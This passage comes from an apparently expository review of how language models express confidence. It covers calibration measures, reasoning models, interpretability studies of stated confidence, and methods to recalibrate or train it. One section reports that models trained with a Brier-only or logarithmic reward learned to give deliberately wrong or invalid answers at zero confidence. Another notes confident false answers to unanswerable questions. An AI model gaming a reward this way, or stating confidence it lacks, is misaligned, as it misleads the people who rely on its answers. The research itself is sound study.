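Neither type of confidence was better for every model on the ordinary measures. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token confidence for GPT-4 (0.259 against 0.388), GPT-4o and Llama 2 70B. Token confidence had the lower ECE for Mistral-7B and both Llama 3.1 models (0.397 against 0.693 for the 8-billion-parameter version). For all six models, the type with the lower ECE also had the lower Brier score.

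### Reasoning before stating confidence

A model can state its confidence before or after it reasons, and *CALIBER* explains that this timing determines what information the confidence can depend on. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its confidence can reflect only how hard the question looks. Confidence stated afterwards can also depend on the text of the solution, including any failed checks or alternatives.

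Early studies found that reasoning before answering did little to improve calibration. Tian and colleagues found that it did not improve the calibration of chat models' stated confidence, and Xiong and colleagues found that it lowered ECE mainly by making more answers right. A fluent solution may make an answer look well supported even if the solution contains a mistake.

Those models reasoned only because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer and often try several approaches or revisit earlier steps. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* paired six such models with non-reasoning counterparts of about the same size and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. In five of the pairs, the two models had different training, so something other than the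 reasoning could have changed their confidence. The sixth reasoning model, Qwen3, can answer with or without long reasoning, so it gives the cleanest comparison.

Reasoning models also tended to be better calibrated on Jiang and colleagues' factual questions. All five were among the six best calibrated of the 12 models, averaged over both types of question and over the original and translated versions. Higher accuracy can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were both more accurate than four of the five reasoning models, yet at least one of them was outside the top six and so worse calibrated than all five.

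These comparisons between models do not show that reasoning makes confidence accurate in absolute terms. The average ECE of 0.50 on local questions includes the reasoning models, and some reasoning models have calibration errors of around 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. Reasoning can reveal that a calculation doesn't work out, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and may offer few signs that the fact is missing.

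### Why the final token looks certain

Long reasoning makes the token probability of the final answer a poor measure of confidence. Suppose a model solves the same problem many times, reaching 42 in 60% of its solutions and 36 in the other 40%. Each time, it writes a sentence such as "so the total is 42" before giving its final answer. It then only has to copy the number, so the final answer has a probability of about 0.99 whether it is 42 or 36.

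The 0.99 is a correct probability, but it is the probability of the answer given the reasoning that precedes it. The probability of answer $a$ given only the question $q$ is an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

In the example, this is about 0.60 for 42. Almost all the uncertainty is in which solution the model writes, $P(r \mid q)$, rather than in the final token. This is why Ma and colleagues found final-answer probabilities close to 1 for both right and wrong answers. Consistency confidence estimates $P(a \mid q)$ directly, but it requires the model to write several long solutions.

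Stated confidence can avoid the problem, because the number the model writes can reflect doubts raised in its reasoning. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared stated confidence with recalibrated token probabilities. Token probabilities were generally better at separating right from wrong answers in non-reasoning models, but stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of seven cases with reasoning models. This is evidence that token probabilities had lost their usual advantage, but not that stated confidence is generally better. The researchers give the same explanation, that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning.

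### More reasoning effort, and declining to answer

Some models let users set how much the model reasons. On ffrench-Constant and colleagues' questions, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. All three settings use the same underlying model, so differences in training cannot explain the result. But the scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs, so the difference between standard and high effort could easily be due to chance. Accuracy changed by less than two points and ECE by about 0.01. These results are some evidence that low effort worsens the Brier score, but no evidence that high effort improves on standard effort.

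Reasoning training may also make models less likely to say that they don't know. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark with many kinds of unanswerable question, showed that such training can weaken models' ability to do so and lead to confident false answers. This may be because developers train reasoning mostly on problems with checkable solutions, so models learn to keep working until they have an answer and get little practice at recognising when there is none.

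This finding is compatible with better calibration in reasoning models. Calibration studies mostly use answerable questions and compare a model's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct. They rarely include questions with a false premise or missing information, so a model could be well calibrated on TriviaQA and still invent answers to questions that have none.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5

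Tests of more recent models show that highly capable models can still be overconfident, and that calibration differs between developers' models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies as question-answering agents and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly all its answers between 90 and 100. Its average confidence in those answers was about 98%, but only about 82% were right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of ratings. Its answers rated 90 to 100 were close to calibrated with clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material. With clean inputs, its answers rated 80 to 89 were less well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 65%, but there were only 20 of them, too few for a firm estimate.

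GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was far more overconfident about research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the model list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It gave a probability for each, then worked on them for almost three weeks with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that others had already settled and five without a clear true-or-false statement, leaving 87.

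| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Mean stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities imply about 54 solutions, but it solved nine of the open conjectures, each with a computer-checked proof. The probabilities were very poor forecasts, with an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by stating 10% for every conjecture. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly complete proof.

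Like P(IK), these forecasts estimate the model's chance of solving a problem. The model made them before doing most of the work, so they are weak evidence of how well it would judge its own completed proofs. The selection also makes the overconfidence look worse, because the model kept only problems it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. The list therefore includes many problems whose difficulty it underestimated and leaves out any it wrongly judged too hard.

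The model's confidence was more useful for choosing which conjectures to try first than for estimating the chance of solving them. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75% (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine conjectures solved, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.91, and several of the nine shared a method.

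## Whether stated confidence reflects an internal estimate

A model that writes "95%" may be reporting something it has computed about its answer, or just writing a number that often follows such a request. Comparing stated confidence with correctness cannot fully distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have also studied what stated confidence predicts about a model's behaviour and how the model computes it.

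### The sceptical argument

Sceptics argue that a stated percentage carries no information about whether the model's own answer is right, because the percentage is text that the model generates, and models learn to generate such text from how people talk.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) make a strong case for this view in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They argue that a model learns how people express confidence, "not how often they are right when they do". They think larger models would not solve the problem because it comes from the training material, so calibration has to come from outside, for example from recalibration on labelled data. But they accept that a model's self-assessment can be informative on familiar kinds of question, and say that it gets worse on unfamiliar ones. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and in the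 paper they argue for a different class of model, trained directly on numerical records.

Stated confidence is generated text, but so are answers, and the answer "Paris" can still be informative about the capital of France. Whether a stated confidence is informative depends on what the model computes it from. When the model rates an answer, its input includes both the question and the answer.

Stated confidence clusters on 95% and other multiples of five, which looks like imitation of human speech. But Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state confidence using its own success rates, so human speech is not the only possible source.

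Stated confidence can track correctness without reflecting an internal estimate. People sound less sure about obscure questions, which also tend to be harder for models. A model that only imitated people would therefore often state lower confidence where it is more likely to be wrong, and that alone would raise its AUROC above 0.5.

Despite this objection, stated confidence may reflect how hard a question looks rather than whether the model's particular answer is right. In Kim and Kang's test with supplied answers, models barely favoured right answers over plausible wrong ones to the same question, which gives this view some support.

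### Three readings

There are three ways to read a stated confidence:

- **A report of an internal estimate.** The model computes how likely its answer is to be right and writes the result.
- **A partial and distorted report.** The number depends on such an estimate, but loses some of its information or mixes it with other influences, such as a tendency to write high numbers.
- **A habit of speech.** The number depends on the request and on what usually follows it, not on any estimate about the answer.

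An internal estimate would be a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. On the first two readings, changing that pattern should change the stated confidence even if the text stays the same. On the first reading, the stated confidence should also separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the activations do.

### Stated confidence and declining to answer

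Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence predicts when a model declines to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options each. The experiment had four phases:

1. The models answered every question. The researchers recorded the token confidence, recalibrated with a temperature, and then asked each model in a separate prompt to rate its answer with one of ten phrases.
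2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, for declining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's activations and measured how often it declined.
4. They told the models to decline if their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

The confidence scores came from the first phase, so the option to decline could not have influenced them. In the second phase, GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% of all questions in the first phase.

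The table shows how well different measures predicted which questions a model declined in the second phase. The values are pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictors don't help and higher if they help more. The controls are the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how closely it matched the Wikipedia text found for it.

| Model | Controls only | With token confidence | With stated confidence | With both |
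|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence improved the prediction for all four models, even when the prediction already included recalibrated token confidence. The same was true in the fourth phase, although DeepSeek's gain was only 0.002.

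Stated confidence predicts which questions the same model later declines, which a mere habit of speech would have no obvious reason to do. However, questions that look obscure could prompt both low ratings and declining, and the controls only partly rule this out. The measure of topic and wording kept just 23% of the variation in the original data, and the difficulty score came from GPT-4o even in the analyses of other models. The result also doesn't require two separate internal estimates. Two imprecise readings of a single estimate would each improve the prediction, just as two imprecise thermometers give a better temperature than one.

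Predicting a model's behaviour is different from predicting whether it is right. The AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.16 to 0.27, and isotonic regression fitted to other questions lowered it to between 0.005 and 0.032, though the paper's table lists 0.001 for GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the poor calibration came from the scale of the ratings and not from a basic limit of the signal. But isotonic regression could bring the ECE of even random ratings close to 0 by replacing them all with the model's overall accuracy, so the low ECE is not evidence that the ratings were informative.

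### What changing the activations adds

The first two phases show only a correlation, and another factor could cause both low confidence and declining to answer. So in the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's internal state while keeping the questions the same.

One experiment on Gemma used activation steering. It averaged the model's activations at the end of the prompt over 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to declining, and over 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction from low to high confidence. Adding this direction to Gemma's activations on 500 other questions should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of the time with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence,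 compared with about 28% without steering.

This shows that the internal state affects whether Gemma declines, but it is weaker evidence about confidence than it appears. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap in probability between the best answer and the option to decline (option 5), so the direction may partly encode "choose option 5". They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between that option and the real answers. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so this movement is almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain.

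The steering experiment also tracked token probabilities, not stated confidence. The link between stated confidence and declining therefore remains a correlation.

The researchers also fitted linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, to Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in token confidence. Once the activations were included, neither score helped predict the other, so both seem to draw on the same internal state. But the activations predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59. On these questions, stated confidence may have been uninformative largely because the underlying estimate was poor.

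### Computed early and retrieved later

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when a model computes its stated confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, where the model's confidence ratings on a scale of ten phrases had an AUROC of 0.71.

The method relies on the fact that a language model's activations at any token can depend only on that token and the text before it. In the prompt, the question and answer come first, then a line break, then the request for a confidence rating. If activations at the line break influence the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to the rating before it processed the request.

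| Change to the model | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Push the line-break activations towards high or low confidence | It rose or fell |
| Hide the answer's content, then restore the original line-break activations | It dropped to the lowest level, then partly recovered |
| On a high-confidence question, insert line-break activations from a low-confidence one | It fell |
| Stop the last token of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer | It changed in about 10% of cases, the same as in a control |
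| Stop the last token of the prompt from drawing on the line break | It changed in about 21% of cases |

The first three changes had almost no effect when the researchers made them at the token after the line break. Effects at the line break also peaked in earlier layers than those at the last token of the prompt. Both results fit the explanation that the model stores a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it when writing the rating.

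Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%, so the activations contain information about stated confidence that those measures don't capture.

The result of the swap in the third row is hard to explain if stated confidence is only a habit of speech, because the question, the answer and the request all stayed the same. The researchers found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths problems and MMLU, and for the most part in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

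These results don't show that the stored signal is an accurate estimate. It might reflect how familiar an answer looks. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers slightly better than the stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71). The changes had only partial effects, so other routes probably contribute. Cutting the link to the line break had no effect in the original long prompt, and the 21% comes from a shorter one. The researchers suggest that in the long prompt the information travels through the many tokens in between.

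The evidence that models compute confidence while they write an answer is also less direct than the evidence for the other results. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma its earlier answer in a new prompt, which opened with an introduction to the question and that answer. The activations would match those from when Gemma first wrote the answer only if all the preceding text were the same.

A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the same signal helps a model find its mistakes. Stated confidence was a far better predictor than token log-probabilities of which errors a model would detect, and the line-break activations improved the prediction further. The activations also predicted which errors the model could correct, but stated confidence did not. This fits the view that stated confidence is a partial report of the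 model's internal state, because the activations contained useful information that was missing from the rating.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state confidence. They studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

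One study fitted a linear probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for the solution. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that asked it to rate its chances without solving the problem. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

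A probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The two probes had a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer, which suggests that stated confidence depends little on the information about accuracy.

Low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a more convincing test, Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predicted accuracy and removed them from the activations. A probe still explained 96% to 99% as much of the variation in stated confidence as before.

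They also steered the models along a stated-confidence direction. Steering Llama 3.1 8B one way raised its average confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 18%. They then used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question, which lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. In effect, this makes the model state the probe's estimate. The result shows that a probe trained on labelled answers can extract useful information, but not that the model had already combined that information into an estimate of its own. In the line-break experiments, too, probes could predict confidence and correctness from activations at positions where changing the activations had no effect on the rating.

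The two studies also concern different kinds of confidence. Miao and Ungar's confidence prompt contained no answer, so the model's number, like P(IK), predicted whether it would answer the question correctly. Their results therefore do not contradict the finding that a model's rating of a given answer depends on a signal stored after that answer.

Miao and Ungar also report an effect they call reasoning contamination. With a different method of finding the directions, they obtained a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. The name may be misleading, because the prompt asked for the rating first and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request for a solution must therefore have caused the change.

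### Circuits that raise confidence on wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a circuit, a small set of connected parts of the network, that makes models state high confidence in wrong answers. They had the instruction-tuned models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer a factual question and then rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers substituted the right answer and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They selected the cases where the preference fell sharply, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to this drop. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections accounted for most of it, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.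 Many of the same parts of the network were important on all three sets of questions.

A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B tested whether this circuit responds to correctness. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers, such as "architect" for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table shows the replacements and the average change in the preference for high numbers, measured in logits.

| Replacement | Example | Average change |
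|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | "board game" | −8.68 |

Every replacement, including the unrelated phrase, lowered the preference by about the same amount. The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the model gave the answer, not to whether the answer is right. This may partly explain why instruction-tuned models are more confident in answers that appear in their own turn of the conversation.

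The researchers' choice of cases limits the conclusion. In other cases, the right answer raised confidence, and the same analysis found a different circuit that shared none of its ten most important parts with the first. So the network is sensitive to correct answers in at least some cases.

Weakening the first circuit greatly reduced the calibration error. For Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 when Zhao and colleagues replaced the output of ten parts of the network with a fixed average. But that average was the same for every question, so it could not add information about which answers were right. The researchers report no AUROC, and their results do not show that the lower ratings separated right answers from wrong ones any better.

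### Which reading fits which findings

Whether stated confidence reflects an internal estimate can depend on the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the small model Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, although only 57% were right. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes on the same model's activations reached between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token. The activations thus contained information about correctness that the stated confidence mostly did not reflect.

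Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence looks much more like a partial, distorted report of an internal estimate than the confidence stated by the models Cacioli tested. Gemma had an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA, and its ratings followed the swapped activations. Model size may not be the only reason for the difference, because Cacioli asked for confidence as a percentage together with the answer, while Kumaran and colleagues asked for it as a phrase in a separate prompt.

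The circuit found by Zhao and colleagues shows one way a model's report of an internal estimate can become distorted. A confidence rating can depend on the answer, as it did in the line-break experiments, and still be too high because the model treats the answer as its own. In Miao and Ungar's results, stated confidence varied between questions, but mostly for reasons unrelated to accuracy. That pattern fits either a badly distorted report or a habit of speech that doesn't reflect an internal estimate.

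No finding establishes the first reading, that stated confidence faithfully reports an internal estimate. The multiple-choice questions in the abstention experiment come closest to fitting it, because Gemma's stated confidence was not much worse at predicting correctness than its activations were (AUROC 0.53 versus 0.59). But token confidence did better than both, at 0.63.

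## Correcting confidence and training models to state it

A model's activations and token probabilities often contain more information about correctness than its stated confidence. Developers can correct a confidence score after the model produces it, or train the model to state a better one.

### Recalibration with labelled answers

Recalibration uses questions with known answers to learn a function from a model's scores to its accuracy, and leaves the model unchanged. Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature $T$. Applied to one score $c$, it is

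$$f(c) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{T}\right), \qquad s = \log\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When a question has several options, the same method divides all their logits by $T$ before the softmax. Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt introduced in 1999, fits two numbers, so it can shift the scores as well as stretch them:

$$f(c) = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Both methods choose their numbers to minimise the logarithmic penalty on the labelled answers. Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It finds the function with the smallest squared error among all those that never fall as the score rises:

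$$\min_f \sum_i \bigl(f(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(c) \le f(c') \text{ whenever } c < c'$$

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling, a simpler variant of Platt scaling, and found that it was often the most effective way to calibrate their image and document classifiers.

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in ten answers, eight of which are right, and 80% confidence in ten others, four of which are right. The table shows how each method changes these scores.

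| Method | Confidence of the first ten | Confidence of the other ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.275 | 0.291 | 0.71 |
| Temperature scaling ($T$ = 3.4) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.148 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Platt scaling ($a$ = 1.15, $b$ = −2.0) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Temperature scaling removes only about half of the error because it cannot lower a score from above 0.5 to the second group's accuracy of 40%. The other two methods match both groups' accuracies exactly, which gives an ECE of 0. The ECE would probably be higher on new answers, since the example tests each function on the answers used to fit it.

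### Why recalibration does not improve the ranking

The AUROC depends only on whether each right answer has higher confidence than each wrong one. If the recalibration function $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(c^+) > f(c^-)$ exactly when $c^+ > c^-$, where $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the confidences of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC doesn't change. In the example, the four right answers at 80% still rank below the two wrong answers at 95%, and the ten answers at 95% remain tied.

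In practice, the AUROC can change slightly. Isotonic regression may give several neighbouring scores the same value, which turns some comparisons into ties. Temperature scaling can change the confidence ranking of questions with more than two options. Suppose the top option on one question has a probability of 0.52 and the other three have 0.16 each, while on another question two options have 0.50 each. At a temperature of 2, the 0.52 falls to 0.38 and the 0.50 does not change, so the two questions swap places. The new ranking also depends on the probabilities of the rejected options, but this extra information is not guaranteed to improve it.

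### How many labels, and for which questions

More flexible correction functions need more labelled answers. If a model is 70% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from 400 answers has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a few hundred labels can be enough to correct general overconfidence. Isotonic regression estimates each step of its curve only from the answers on that step, and with 25 answers the standard error is about 9 points. If the three lowest-scoring labelled answers are all wrong, it assigns a confidence of 0 to every future answer in that range. Isotonic regression therefore suits larger sets, such as the roughly 2,500 questions that Giovannotti and Gammerman used for their related method on BoolQ.

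More labels of the same kind do not help when the questions change. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. In the example, if harder questions lowered the accuracy of answers stated with 95% confidence from 80% to 50%, the corrected confidence of 80% would be 30 percentage points too high. Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa model had this problem, as the temperature that worked on SWAG hardly helped on HellaSwag.

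### Comparing an answer with its rivals

Some corrections need no labelled answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, check whether a model's confidence ratings contradict each other. A model with no information about a person might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. They use the term suggestibility for a model's tendency to give a claim about an unfamiliar subject more confidence because the claim appears in the prompt.

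Their method, DiNCo, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and rates its answer. In the main tests, the rating is P(True).
2. The model generates rival answers, called distractors. A search procedure collects the most probable ones that differ from each other.
3. The model rates each rival in a separate prompt. If it saw all the candidates together, it could make the ratings add up to 100% by simple arithmetic and so hide the contradiction.
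4. The program divides the answer's rating by the total.

If $c_0$ is the rating of the answer and $c_i$ that of rival $i$, the normalised confidence is

$$c_{\text{norm}} = \frac{c_0}{\max\bigl(1,\; c_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i\bigr)}$$

A separate small language model sets the weights $w_i$, lowering the weight of any rival that repeats another or does not contradict the answer. The maximum keeps the rating unchanged when the total is below 1. For example, if the answer gets 0.9 and two distinct rivals get 0.6 and 0.3, the normalised confidence is 0.9/1.8 = 0.50. DiNCo then averages this number with consistency confidence. If four of five samples agree with the answer, the final score is (0.50 + 0.80)/2 = 0.65.

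The table shows results on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC. The consistency score uses ten samples, and DiNCo uses five samples and five rivals.

| Model | P(True) | Consistency | Normalised P(True) | DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
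| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |

Normalising raised the AUROC for all four models, which recalibration could not have done, because the ratings of the rival answers add information about each question. Averaging the normalised confidence with consistency confidence improved ranking further, though for Qwen3-1.7B it made calibration worse than normalising alone. Extra sampling could not replace the rival answers, since consistency confidence from 100 samples still did worse than DiNCo for Qwen3-8B.

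Removing the weights more than doubled the ECE of the normalised score for Qwen3-8B, from 0.171 to 0.358, presumably because other wordings of the same answer then counted as rivals. The method helps less when a model is highly confident in a misconception, because the model then assigns low confidence to the rival answers and the total stays near 1.

DiNCo works less well without token probabilities. On SimpleQA, a version that used only GPT-4.1's text had a lower ECE than consistency confidence (0.161 against 0.220) but a much lower AUROC (0.605 against 0.750). With token probabilities, DiNCo had an ECE of 0.089 and an AUROC of 0.786.

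### Training the confidence tokens

Lin and colleagues had to give GPT-3 a target percentage for every training example. *ConfTuner* avoids this by applying the Brier score to the probabilities of the confidence tokens. The model answers a question, and the program reads the probability $q_i$ of each number $i$ that the model could write next on a scale from 0 to $N$. The training penalty is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

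This is the squared error one would expect from drawing a number at random according to those probabilities. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(\frac{i}{N} - p\right)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the sum depends on the model's confidence. It is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $p$, so a model can learn to state a probability from answers that are each marked just once as right or wrong.

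The researchers trained three open models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They needed only one answer to each question, and training took about four minutes. The table shows the models' stated confidence before and after training.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.602 → 0.682 |
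| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.622 → 0.766 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.372 → 0.174 | 0.508 → 0.739 |

The improvement carried over to TriviaQA, which the models had not been trained on. But Qwen2.5-7B remained badly overconfident even on new HotpotQA questions. Training also reduced accuracy somewhat, with Llama's falling from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 74.4% to 72.0% on TriviaQA.

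Calibration still depended on the training questions. When the researchers trained Llama on GSM8K's maths problems instead, its ECE was lower on GSM8K (0.075 against 0.128) but higher on TriviaQA (0.100 against 0.039) and HotpotQA (0.231 against 0.041).

Much of Llama's gain from training was in calibration. The untrained model's P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.669 over five tests, compared with 0.674 for the trained model's stated confidence, and it ranked TriviaQA answers better (0.775 compared with 0.682). Its average ECE was far worse, at 0.343 compared with 0.108, but the researchers did not recalibrate P(True), which someone with 2,000 labelled questions and access to token probabilities could have done.

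### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward takes no account of confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence $q$:

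$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as before, so the average reward is

$$ p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model scores highest on average when it states its true probability of being right. Its average score is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if that answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% scores 0.49 on average, and one that states 100% scores 0.40.

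The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect. A logarithmic penalty can also favor deliberately wrong answers, even when combined with the reward for correctness, because it can grow without limit. With equal weights and natural logarithms, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. In a small guessing game, a model trained with this penalty gave an invalid answer nearly every time. This did not happen on HotpotQA, where the results were only slightly worse than with the Brier penalty.

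The main experiment trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The other tests in the table are TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GPQA, CommonsenseQA and two sets of maths problems.

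| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, with its answer's token confidence | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same model, rated by a second trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
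| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Token confidence ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence on HotpotQA, but not on the other tests. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. A model trained with the penalty but without the analysis still had an ECE of only 0.09 on HotpotQA, whereas adding an analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

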